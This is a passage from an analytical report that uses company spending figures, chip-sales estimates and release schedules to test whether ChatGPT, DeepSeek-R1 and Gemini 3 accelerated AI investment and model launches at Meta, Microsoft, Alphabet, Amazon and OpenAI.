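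Meta is the best test of the four because it had published a forecast of its 2023 capital spending, $34–37 billion, before ChatGPT came out. Meta lowered the range to $30–33 billion on 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, later cut it to $27–30 billion, and narrowed it to $27–29 billion on 25 October. Actual spending was $28.1 billion, about 21% below the midpoint of the original range. If Meta would have spent that midpoint without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT reduced its 2023 capital spending by an estimated $7.4 billion.

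ChatGPT is an unlikely cause of the cut. Meta's revenue had fallen by 4% in the last quarter of 2022, and it had announced about 11,000 layoffs in November, before ChatGPT's release. But Meta was also redesigning its data centers for AI. Data Center Dynamics (2023) reported that it paused around a dozen construction projects in December 2022 to switch to a design with room for more AI chips. Meta expected the new buildings to cost 31% less and take half as long to build. It canceled several projects and took a charge of $1.34 billion for abandoned data center assets.

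Meta paused data center construction within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so an event study might well attribute the pause to ChatGPT. A company can halt construction in a few days, but developing a new kind of data center takes much longer, so Meta had probably started on the design earlier. It also had other uses for AI hardware. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed AI in February, he credited the "AI discovery engine", which recommends posts and videos on Facebook and Instagram.

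The redesign shows why lower spending doesn't always mean less effort on AI. Meta bought fewer ordinary buildings in 2023 so that it could have better ones for AI later. Meta may also have lost time. In October 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that the company was "bottlenecked" in the size of the models it could train and the number of people it could serve.

### The growth in AI chips

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published the sixfold estimate in October 2026. The underlying data are in H100 equivalents, so a chip with a third of an H100's computing power counts as one third.

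| Quarter | H100s sold | Computing power added (H100 equivalents) | Estimated cost of all AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 32,000 | 91,000 | $2.8 billion |
| Q1 2023 | 57,000 | 117,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Q2 2023 | 151,000 | 245,000 | $6.4 billion |
| Q3 2023 | 260,000 | 394,000 | $9.9 billion |
| Q4 2023 | 422,000 | 534,000 | $12.6 billion |

Over the year, added computing power grew 5.9 times, the number of chips 3.1 times and their estimated cost 4.5 times. Computing power grew fastest because the average chip sold at the end of 2023 was nearly twice as powerful as one sold a year earlier. These estimates have considerable uncertainty. For H100s in the last quarter alone, Epoch AI's range is about 356,000 to 501,000. The figures for 2022 and 2023 cover only NVIDIA and Google, and an incomplete count of TPUs for the last quarter of 2022 slightly exaggerates the growth.

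NVIDIA's data center revenue followed a similar pattern, rising from $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023 to $18.4 billion a year later, about five times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that its chip sales estimates use companies' earnings reports, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

On 24 May 2023 NVIDIA forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the quarter ending in July. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion, so they had underestimated demand by nearly $4 billion even though they had had 25 weeks since ChatGPT's release to take it into account. The forecast is strong evidence of a sudden change in orders, but it doesn't show why customers were ordering. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4, ten weeks earlier, and Google had launched Bard and Microsoft the new Bing.

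### How chip sales could rise while total spending fell

AI chip sales could multiply without raising the hyperscalers' total capital spending because chip sales started from a small base. At Epoch AI's prices, the AI chips in its data cost about $10 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023. Even if the four companies had bought all the additional chips, the extra $22 billion would have equaled only 14% of their 2022 capital spending.

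The four companies bought only some of the additional chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) cites NVIDIA disclosures that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue from 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the five largest cloud companies held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024. If the four companies bought between half and 63% of the additional chips in 2023, they spent roughly $11–14 billion more on AI chips than the year before. Their total capital spending fell by $3.7 billion, so they would have spent $15–18 billion less on everything else. Counting servers and networking equipment for the new chips would make both the increase and the decrease larger.

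Much of this apparent large-scale reallocation was not a decision to give up one thing for another. Amazon's non-cloud spending fell by $10.7 billion, which could account for most of the reduction, but the money Amazon saved on its building program did not pay for Microsoft's chips. The evidence for reallocation is stronger within Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet bought many more AI chips while its total spending hardly changed. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed lower spending in the third quarter of 2023 to fewer servers and less construction during the move to the new design, and to the timing of payments.

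Supply limits also held spending down. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that buyers waited eight to eleven months for an H100 in late 2023 and three to four months by February 2024. A company that ordered in October 2023 and waited eight months or more recorded most of the spending in its accounts for 2024.

The main bottleneck was a packaging step called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the processor and its high-speed memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC could make enough processors, but it could not package them fast enough. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of customers' needs for packaging and expected the shortage to last around a year and a half. Epoch AI estimates that packaging and memory still limited the output of AI chips in 2025.

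The shortage delayed some of Microsoft's spending too. Its capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2023 was lower than the company expected because a delivery of outside computing capacity slipped into the next quarter. But a chip shortage does not explain why Amazon and Meta built less, since neither needed H100s to put up a building. A company in a great hurry might have started the buildings first, to have them ready when the chips arrived.

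When chips are scarce, buyers who get more mostly leave fewer for others, so ChatGPT could have increased the industry's total computing power in 2023 only by leading manufacturers to expand production. NVIDIA and TSMC greatly increased output that year, but some of the increase came from the planned introduction of a new chip.

### Microsoft's leases

If companies committed money in 2023 that they could not spend until later, their signed contracts should have grown faster than their capital expenditure. Each June, Microsoft discloses the value of leases it has signed that have not yet begun, most of which are for data centers.

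Microsoft's leases that had not yet started came to about $16 billion in June 2022. Its *Annual Report 2023* gives $42.1 billion for June 2023, 2.6 times as much, made up of $34.4 billion in finance leases and $7.7 billion in operating leases. A year later the total was about $117 billion. Leases that did start in the year to June 2023 were worth $6.6 billion, 30% less than the year before. Anyone who looked only at those would have concluded that Microsoft was slowing down, even though its future commitments were growing.

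This is good evidence for the delay, but the accounting year began in July 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft could have signed some of the leases before then. The sums also cover many years of payments, because the leases outstanding in June 2023 were due to start between mid-2023 and mid-2030 and to run for up to 18 years. Spread over ten years, $42.1 billion is about $4 billion a year, a tenth of Microsoft's capital expenditure in 2023. The larger jump, of about $75 billion, came in the year to June 2024, when ChatGPT was well established and Microsoft had more evidence of what customers would pay for.

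Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so its leases also can't show how a company reacted to a rival. They show how a company that expected more business from a breakthrough made commitments years ahead. Comparable figures for Alphabet and Amazon would be better evidence about competition.

### The H100, the pandemic and GPT-4

NVIDIA would have launched the H100 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 39,000 H100s in the second half of 2022, and customers had ordered most of those before ChatGPT's release. Each H100 has about three times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100, so buyers switching to it would have added more computing capacity in 2023 than in 2022 even if they had bought the same number of chips.

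The changeover also made 2022 a poor baseline, because growth looks steeper when measured from a lull than from a normal year. Sales of the A100, including its version for China, fell by 38% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, while the total computing power of NVIDIA chips sold per quarter hardly grew, from 71,000 to 77,000 H100 equivalents.

The longer-run trend gives a rough idea of how much the choice of starting quarter matters. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If a total grows at a steady rate, the amount added each quarter grows at the same rate. Extending that trend from the last quarter of 2022 gives about 177,000 H100 equivalents from NVIDIA in the last quarter of 2023. The actual figure was 450,000, or 2.5 times as many. Extending it from the second quarter of 2022, before the lull, gives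 about 249,000, and the actual figure was 1.8 times that. Sales were well above the trend in both cases, but starting from the earlier quarter cuts the percentage excess by about half. The trend itself includes the surge of 2023, so the true excess may be somewhat larger.

The pandemic distorts total capital spending in the opposite direction, because it left an unusually high base. The growth from 2020 to 2022 is not a believable counterfactual for later years, because Amazon was already cutting back in 2022 and Meta had increased its capital expenditure by about 66% that year, a pace it could hardly keep up while its revenue was falling. In Vanguard's series, total spending grew by about 28% a year between 2020 and 2022. Had that continued, it would have reached $261 billion in 2024, more than the $241 billion the companies actually spent. By that measure, ChatGPT had not raised total spending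 above its earlier path even two years after its release.

GPT-4's effect is harder to separate from ChatGPT's. Epoch AI mentions both when it describes the surge of 2023, and GPT-4 came out only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Companies that ordered chips in April may have been responding to ChatGPT's audience or to GPT-4's better performance. OpenAI would very probably have released GPT-4 even if it had never released ChatGPT, and a striking demonstration of GPT-4's abilities would have prompted some of the same orders a few months later, so ChatGPT at most made those orders happen sooner.

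### Customer demand or fear of rivals

A cloud company may buy chips because it fears a competitor's model, or because its customers want to rent them. ChatGPT could have caused both kinds of purchase, and both add computing power. Only purchases driven by fear of a rival support the idea of a race, because even a company with no competitors would have reason to buy chips its customers want to rent.

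OpenAI used only a small part of the new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. Chips sold during 2023 added about 1.29 million H100 equivalents, so OpenAI's whole fleet, including older chips, equaled about 8% of that year's sales. Most of the growth must have come from other buyers: cloud companies serving their own customers, Meta for its recommendation systems, start-ups, and developers trying to catch up.

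Differences between companies suggest that customer demand drove capital spending in 2023 more than fear of rivals did. Microsoft, which had hundreds of millions of people using AI features every month, raised its spending by 45%. Alphabet, whose search business ChatGPT threatened, raised its spending by 2%, and Amazon, which was behind in generative AI, cut its cloud investment by 10%. If fear had been the main cause, the companies with the most to lose from ChatGPT should have increased their spending most. The evidence from Amazon is weaker because it might have bought more H100s if NVIDIA had sold it more. Alphabet's nearly flat total also includes growing purchases of TPUs, which could have been a response to either demand or fear.

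By the winter of 2023–24, all three companies that had held back were forecasting higher capital spending for 2024. Alphabet said its spending would be "notably larger". Amazon expected an increase, mainly for generative AI, but said it was still working through its plans and gave no figure. Meta had forecast $30–35 billion in October, with growth from servers and from construction of its redesigned data centers. The midpoint of that range, $32.5 billion, was $3 billion less than Meta had planned to spend in 2023 before ChatGPT was released.

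## Two OpenAI releases said to have been brought forward

Pichai's estimate for Bard didn't include a planned date, but two OpenAI models had earlier schedules that can be compared with their actual launches. Reporters wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI had brought forward o3-mini, a small reasoning model, because of DeepSeek-R1. In December 2025 they wrote that it had brought forward GPT-5.2 because of Google's Gemini 3. Based on the schedules, GPT-5.2 could have been brought forward by at most 20 days and o3-mini by only about a week, though o3-mini probably didn't move at all.

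### o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o3-mini and the larger o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. At the event, which Willison (2024) covered in *Live blog*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" and the full o3 "shortly after that". On 17 January 2025, three days before R1's release, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and said OpenAI had finalized a version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", as Windows Central reported.

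R1 caused alarm about a week after its release. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in the American App Store, and NVIDIA's shares fell 17% that day. Altman called R1 "impressive" and promised to "pull up some releases", which Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took to mean that OpenAI would launch them sooner.

OpenAI launched o3-mini on Friday 31 January. Hours earlier, WIRED had reported that the launch was "ahead of its originally planned schedule", as quoted in investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), WIRED reported that OpenAI had brought the launch forward in response to R1. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule.

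| Reading of the plan | Expected launch | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| "Around the end of January" | 31 January | None |
| Two weeks from 17 January | 31 January | None |
| Three weeks from 17 January | 7 February | 7 days earlier |

Someone who had read Altman's two statements would have guessed the right day without ever hearing of DeepSeek. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written shortly before the launch, used roughly this approach and predicted that o3-mini would arrive that Thursday or Friday, or early the next week at the latest. OpenAI had already said that it would launch something in those days, but an event study would find only that the launch came eleven days after R1 and four days after the market fell, which looks like a quick reply.

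WIRED and OpenAI may both have been right. "Around the end of January" can include the first days of February, so OpenAI might have planned internally to launch on Tuesday 4 February, then moved the launch up four days to Friday 31 January without breaking its public schedule. Or o3-mini may have been running late when R1 appeared, and managers restored the original date. The shift could then be more than a week, although a long delay seems unlikely for a model that OpenAI had already finalized. An internal calendar from the weekend before R1 would settle the matter.

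Altman's promise is little help because he didn't say which releases he meant. One may have been deep research, a ChatGPT research agent built on o3, which came out within days of o3-mini. In December he had given a rough date for the full o3, but it came out later than planned.

An estimate of zero would also cover only R1's effect, and OpenAI already faced competition when it made the December plan. Willison noted during the preview that DeepSeek, Google and the Chinese developer Qwen had all released reasoning models since September (DeepSeek's was an early version of R1). According to SiliconANGLE, WIRED's sources also said that OpenAI had traded some "experimental rigor" for speed when it launched o1 that September. If OpenAI chose the end of January because it thought rivals were close behind, competition had sped up o3-mini before R1 existed as a product, and a comparison with the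 December plan cannot show that effect.

### What else OpenAI changed after R1

Access to o3-mini changed more visibly than its release date. Altman's post of 17 January did not mention free users. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, he announced that they would get the model too, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* reported. At launch, OpenAI (2025) described it as the first reasoning model available to free users of ChatGPT. R1 could have prompted this change, but the fall in share prices could not have, because it came four days after the announcement. OpenAI may also have made the decision earlier and announced it later. It called o3-mini its most cost-efficient reasoning model, which made it an obvious choice to offer for free.

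The change in the limit for paying customers is easier to trace. On 26 January Altman said ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get 100 o3-mini queries a day. When the model launched five days later, OpenAI allowed 150. The panic over DeepSeek fell between the two announcements, so it may well have been the reason for the extra 50. Because new chips take a long time to arrive, the extra queries had to run on computing power OpenAI already had, so the increase would be a small reallocation.

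Free access changed surprisingly little in practice. Six months after it began, less than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. That share rose to 7% after OpenAI launched GPT-5, which decides for the user when to reason at length. Willison quotes these figures from Altman, who gave them in August 2025.

On 6 February, 17 days after R1's release, OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning. Its earlier reasoning models had shown only a brief overview, because OpenAI wanted to keep rivals from using the full text, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 showed its reasoning to everyone. OpenAI still withheld the raw reasoning, Mezha.Media (2025) reported.

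R1 is a more convincing cause of OpenAI's decision to show the reasoning than of the launch date. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that when the company briefed people before o1's release, seeing the reasoning live was usually their "aha" moment. OpenAI therefore knew how much people liked seeing the reasoning and had hidden it anyway. R1 made hiding it less attractive to users and also less useful, since competitors could now study R1's reasoning instead. But OpenAI had not previously given a date for showing the reasoning, so the shift can't be measured in days, and showing it did not make the model more capable.

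If R1 had made OpenAI rush out its best work, the effect should have been clearest in the full o3. Its schedule changed repeatedly.

| When | Plan for the full o3 | Plan for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Shortly after the end of January | – |
| Early 2025 | February or March | – |
| 12 February 2025 | No separate release | Within months |
| 4 April 2025 | In a couple of weeks | In a few months |
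| Actual release | 16 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 |

Waters (2025), in *OpenAI to Unify AI Models with GPT-5 Launch*, attributes the February or March date to Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. o3 missed the end of March by 16 days. Altman said in the roadmap of 12 February, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that o3 would reach users only as part of GPT-5. GPT-5 did not arrive until August, so o3 was 113 days early under that plan. OpenAI announced both plans, so an analyst could use either to support a story about R1. The December plan is the best counterfactual because it came before R1, and measured against it o3 was roughly two months late.

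Altman's explanation in April was mostly about GPT-5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* reported that OpenAI could make it much better than first thought, was finding it hard to combine all the parts smoothly, and wanted enough computing capacity for the demand it expected. None of these reasons has an obvious link to DeepSeek. Competition may have made OpenAI less willing to hold back o3 while GPT-5 was late, and Fortune (2025) described the company as under pressure to show that it still led at the time of the April launch. But the work had begun long before. The Decoder reported from the World Economic Forum in January that OpenAI was already training o3's successor. Weil said there that going from o1 to o3 had taken three months and that he expected the next steps to take less. Anyone who credits DeepSeek with shorter gaps later in 2025 would have to explain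 why Weil forecast them when R1 was at most a few days old.

The open-weight models of August 2025 are the response that took longest. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. OpenAI had not released such a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In a Reddit question-and-answer session after the o3-mini launch, Altman said that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness, but that colleagues disagreed and that it was "not our current highest priority" (full reply in Willison, 2025). On 31 March, 70 days after R1, he announced that OpenAI would release an open model within months. OpenAI then postponed it twice, first to do more with a research result and then for more safety testing, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. It released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b,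 on 5 August, 197 days after R1.

That is enough time to change course and prepare a new model, so lead time doesn't rule R1 out. Altman also came close to confirming the link when he said that without an OpenAI model the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor (Windows Central). Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, did not think the plan was a big reaction to DeepSeek. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, cites Rao and others in the industry on the business reasons: banks and manufacturers wanted models they could run on their own machines, and Meta was winning over developers with its free Llama models.

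The idea of releasing an open model was also older than R1. Reuters' *OpenAI readies new open-source AI model* (2023) relayed a May 2023 report from The Information that OpenAI was preparing one. OpenAI did not release it for more than two years, so the earlier plan does not rule out an effect from R1. Chinese competition probably led OpenAI to act on the idea, though DeepSeek was not the only Chinese company releasing open models. The release did not extend what AI could do. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) puts the larger model nearly level with o4-mini, which the company had been selling since April.

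### GPT-5.2 and the code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it topped industry leaderboards. In a memo to staff on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He also promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, would come out the following week, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

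That Friday, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of the model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to Tuesday 9 December (cited in Sun, 2025). OpenAI released it on Thursday 11 December.

If "later in December" meant the last day of the month, the launch on 11 December came 20 days early, the largest shift these dates allow. The shift would have been 22 days if OpenAI had kept to 9 December. But few companies would launch an important product on New Year's Eve. OpenAI had finished its run of announcements on 20 December the year before, and if it was aiming for the same date in 2025, the shift was nine days. If the original date was in the same week as the actual launch, the shift was a day or so.

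The evidence for the original date is also weaker than for o3-mini. Altman publicly gave a January target for o3-mini before R1 existed, while the December schedule comes from unnamed people who spoke after Gemini 3 was released.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disputed that GPT-5.2 was a reaction. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) also reports her saying that OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Customers who test early versions had been using it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working model before Altman sent his memo.

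Simo had a reason to make the launch look unhurried, but her account of the code red is plausible. Altman's memo announced both the code red and the coming model, so OpenAI had probably already picked the launch week. It could have done so in the 13 days between Gemini 3's release and the memo. The code red would then not explain the date, though Gemini 3 still might. Simo also said that people should not see the model as a direct response to Gemini 3. That is surely true of the model itself, which OpenAI could not have built in 23 days, but her statement is weaker evidence of why the company launched it when it did.

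According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees asked to delay GPT-5.2 so they could keep improving it. Their request supports the view that managers were choosing between a better model and an earlier one. It doesn't show that the date had moved, because people who build a product often want more time even when the schedule hasn't changed.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so the interval between releases fell from 97 days to 29. Most of that drop cannot be attributed to Gemini 3 if The Verge's sources were right that OpenAI already planned to release GPT-5.2 in December. Even a launch on 31 December would have come only 49 days after GPT-5.1, so at least 48 days of the 68-day drop were already planned.

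The code red clearly moved people and computing power. Simo said that OpenAI had increased the resources devoted to ChatGPT and had used the declaration to define what could wait. Advertising was the main project delayed. Fortune (2025) also lists an expanded shopping business and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, and notes that OpenAI had been counting on these projects for revenue. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had also told teams to pause work on the video app Sora 2 and on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. If staff did put long-term research aside to improve a chatbot, the emergency slowed the work people usually mean when they say the race is speeding up.

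The code red was less unusual than it sounds. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one thing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Altman said they usually lasted six or eight weeks and that he expected one or perhaps two a year. With two a year, OpenAI would spend 12 to 16 weeks under code red, or 23–31% of the time, and many launches would fall within one by chance. Altman also said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's numbers less than he had feared, as Windows Central reported, and he expected the code red to end in January.

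### When earlier launches could speed up research

GPT-5.2 was a large improvement on GPT-5. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with GPT-5's 38.8% four months earlier. But the model had that ability as soon as OpenAI finished it, so launching on 11 December instead of 31 December would only have let customers use it sooner.

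Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and waits 30 days before launching each one. If pressure from a rival cuts that wait to 10 days, every later launch comes 20 days earlier, but the company still finishes a model every 90 days. After four models, users are 20 days ahead, not 80. Shortening the wait can never bring a launch forward by more than 30 days.

The result is different if work on each model can start only after the previous one is public, for example because each developer learns from the other's latest release. Every day saved before a launch then also brings forward the start of work on the next model. The table shows both cases, counting from the day the first model is finished.

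| Launch | Work continues regardless: 30-day wait | 10-day wait | Gain | Work starts at the previous launch: 30-day wait | 10-day wait | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 30 | Day 10 | 20 days | Day 30 | Day 10 | 20 days |
| Second | Day 120 | Day 100 | 20 days | Day 150 | Day 110 | 40 days |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 190 | 20 days | Day 270 | Day 210 | 60 days |
| Fourth | Day 300 | Day 280 | 20 days | Day 390 | Day 310 | 80 days |

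OpenAI's work looks much more like the first case. It was training o3's successor before it released o3, and it had been building GPT-5.2 for months before GPT-5.1 came out. Early launches could therefore speed up its research only by giving it something it was short of, such as money or information from users.

A few days' head start brings in little money. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to earn nearly $10 billion in 2025, or about $27 million a day. If a new model raised that by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, launching it 20 days sooner would earn about $27 million more, a tiny share of the $1.4 trillion in deals OpenAI had to finance. An early launch could matter far more if it stopped customers from leaving for Google or reassured the investors from whom OpenAI hoped to raise another $100 billion. But OpenAI had put off advertising to concentrate on ChatGPT, and a long enough delay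 to advertising could cost more than the early launch brought in.

Data from users can help when researchers are waiting for it. Users find faults and ask for things that developers did not anticipate, and developers can use this in training the next model. The benefit depends on whether the data arrives before developers have settled how to train that model. It also depends on how many people use the current one, and few used the free version of o3-mini.

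Copying by rivals is the most plausible way for the gains to build up, because a company can't learn from a rival's model until it can use that model. One method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* reports that after R1 came out, OpenAI said Chinese companies were constantly trying to distill American models, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so. If DeepSeek did use o1's outputs to start training R1, as some suspected, launching o1 later could have delayed R1.

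Other developers could also learn from R1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in the week of the market fall that anyone could now use R1 to turn another strong model into a reasoning model. He called it "a one-way ratchet forward" for AI capabilities worldwide. Developers who were behind had the most to gain. OpenAI had less to copy because, by Weil's account, it had been at R1's level some months before. Altman expected mainly to have a smaller lead. In the Reddit session, as reported in Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, he wrote, "We will produce better models, but we will maintain less of a lead than ..."

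## Spending plans before and after DeepSeek-R1

In the 17 days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon announced spending plans of $60 billion to $500 billion. Some of this spending was planned or under way before the release, so the dates alone don't show that the companies were responding to DeepSeek. Builders had been working on OpenAI's first site since the previous June, Amazon was already spending at the rate it announced, and Alphabet had told investors in October to expect an increase. R1 may still have changed some of the amounts, but it is hard to tell by how much or in which direction.

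| Date | Event | Days from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Construction begins at Abilene, Texas, later the first Stargate site | At least 204 before |
| 15 October 2024 | Investors finance the first two Abilene buildings | 97 before |
| 3 January 2025 | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion in its fiscal year | 17 before |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 0 |
| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | 1 after |
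| 24 January 2025 | Meta announces $60–65 billion for 2025 | 4 after |
| 27 January 2025 | NVIDIA's shares fall 17% | 7 after |
| 4 February 2025 | Alphabet announces about $75 billion for 2025 | 15 after |
| 6 February 2025 | Amazon announces about $100 billion or more for 2025 | 17 after |

### What each company had said before R1

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 3 January that the company was on track to spend about $80 billion on AI in the fiscal year that had begun in July 2024, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’* (2025). CFO Dive reports that Microsoft made $20 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of that year, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October to expect more in the next. At the first quarter's rate, the full year's investments would total $80 billion. Microsoft's chief executive,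 Satya Nadella, repeated the figure at Davos in the week R1 came out. He was restating an existing plan, though his remark could be mistaken for a defiant reply to DeepSeek if read alone.

Amazon's plan also continued its existing spending pattern. Axios' *Amazon's cost focus continues amid AI boom* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected to spend about $75 billion that year and said, "I suspect we'll spend more than that in 2025". Fortune (2025) dates the plan for about $100 billion to 6 February. On that day's earnings call, Amazon said it had spent $26.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and that this was "reasonably representative" of each quarter to come. That quarter ended 20 days before R1's release, and four quarters at the same rate would total about $105 billion.

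Alphabet is harder to judge because its earlier forecast was vague. In Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call*, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, forecast another increase for 2025, though "likely not the same percent step-up" as in 2024, when spending rose by more than 60% to about $53 billion. The $75 billion Alphabet announced in February, a 42% rise, fits that forecast, but so would almost any sum from $54 billion to $85 billion. It was well above the rate Alphabet had reached by the end of 2024, when it spent $14 billion in a quarter, or $56 billion a year. Of the four companies, Alphabet had the most room to raise its plan in response to R1.

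Even so, some of Alphabet's increase came too early for R1 to have caused it. Alphabet expected to spend $16–18 billion in the first quarter of 2025, mostly on servers and data centers, and R1 came out with only ten weeks of that quarter left. Ashkenazi had also promised in October to say more about 2025 on the next earnings call, so R1 did not determine when Alphabet announced the increase.

Meta had warned in October of "significant capital expenditure growth in 2025", according to Fortune (2024), but gave no figure. *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg gave one in a Facebook post on 24 January. The post came three days before the market fell, so he was not responding to investors' panic. But it came four days after R1, and he could have raised the figure in that time, so it is weaker evidence of a prior plan than Microsoft's.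 However, the post also announced a data center of more than two gigawatts, and Meta can hardly have chosen a site and arranged its electricity in four days.

### Where Stargate came from

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. They could not have negotiated the venture in the one day between R1's release and the announcement. Donald Trump took office the day R1 came out and announced Stargate the next day, so his inauguration explains the timing much better than DeepSeek does.

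The name "Stargate" dates from at least March 2024, when Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relayed a report that the two companies were planning a supercomputer by that name for 2028. According to a Bloomberg feature carried by EnergyNow (2025), Altman pitched the idea to possible backers for half a year before it took shape in mid-2024. He then had many video calls with Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son about how to structure the deal.

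Siegler quotes a press report that Elon Musk had talked with Oracle and the developer Crusoe about housing xAI's computers at the Abilene site, then decided to build his own data center. Oracle and Crusoe began developing the site for OpenAI in June 2024. Construction began the same month, according to Crusoe (2025). On 18 July, Crusoe (2024) announced a 200-megawatt data center that would later expand to 1.2 gigawatts.

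Funding for the first two buildings was in place by 15 October, when Crusoe and two investment firms announced a $3.4 billion joint venture. A large company had already leased the whole project. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the venture, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025).

Crusoe began work on six more buildings in March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. They brought the site to 1.2 gigawatts, the same capacity announced in July 2024, so they do not appear to be a response to R1. Oracle delivered the first racks of NVIDIA chips in June 2025, according to OpenAI, a year after construction started. Crusoe called the schedule "record-setting". At that pace, a site begun the day after R1's release would have received its first servers in January 2026.

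Abilene's history shows when the project started but doesn't explain the $500 billion figure. The joint venture's $3.4 billion is less than 1% of that sum, and the plan reported in March 2024 was for at most $100 billion. The backers may have settled on the larger figure at any time between that report and the announcement. The figure was also a loose intention, since Stargate's owners had not yet named a board or a chief executive four months after announcing it.

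Adding Stargate to the other companies' plans would also count some buildings twice. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle was originally going to lease the Abilene site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI to use. In March 2026, Microsoft took over a neighboring project that OpenAI had declined to pursue, according to Fortune (2026). This is an expansion for Microsoft, but the industry as a whole may end up with no more buildings than if OpenAI had kept the project.

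### How large the surprise was

Investors had expected spending to rise in 2025, but not by this much. Analysts had forecast $51.3 billion for Meta, according to *Zuckerberg sees Meta 2025 Capex at $60bn to $65bn in 2025* (2025). They had forecast about $60 billion for Alphabet, according to *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century*, a Bloomberg column on Advisor Perspectives.

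| Company | Analysts' forecast for 2025 | Company's plan | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $51.3 billion | $62.5 billion (midpoint) | +$11.2 billion (22%) |
| Alphabet | About $60 billion | $75 billion | +$15 billion (25%) |

Deepwater Asset Management's *Investors Still Doubt That the AI Hardware Trade Is Alive and Well* makes a similar comparison for all four companies. Their average expected spending growth for 2025 rose from 23% after their autumn reports to 40% after their winter ones. The extra 17 percentage points would come to about $42 billion if applied to the $246 billion that the four spent in 2024. But their plans totaled only $320–325 billion, or growth of 30–32%. Deepwater's average is probably higher because it weights each company equally. A reasonable range for the total surprise is $20–40 billion.

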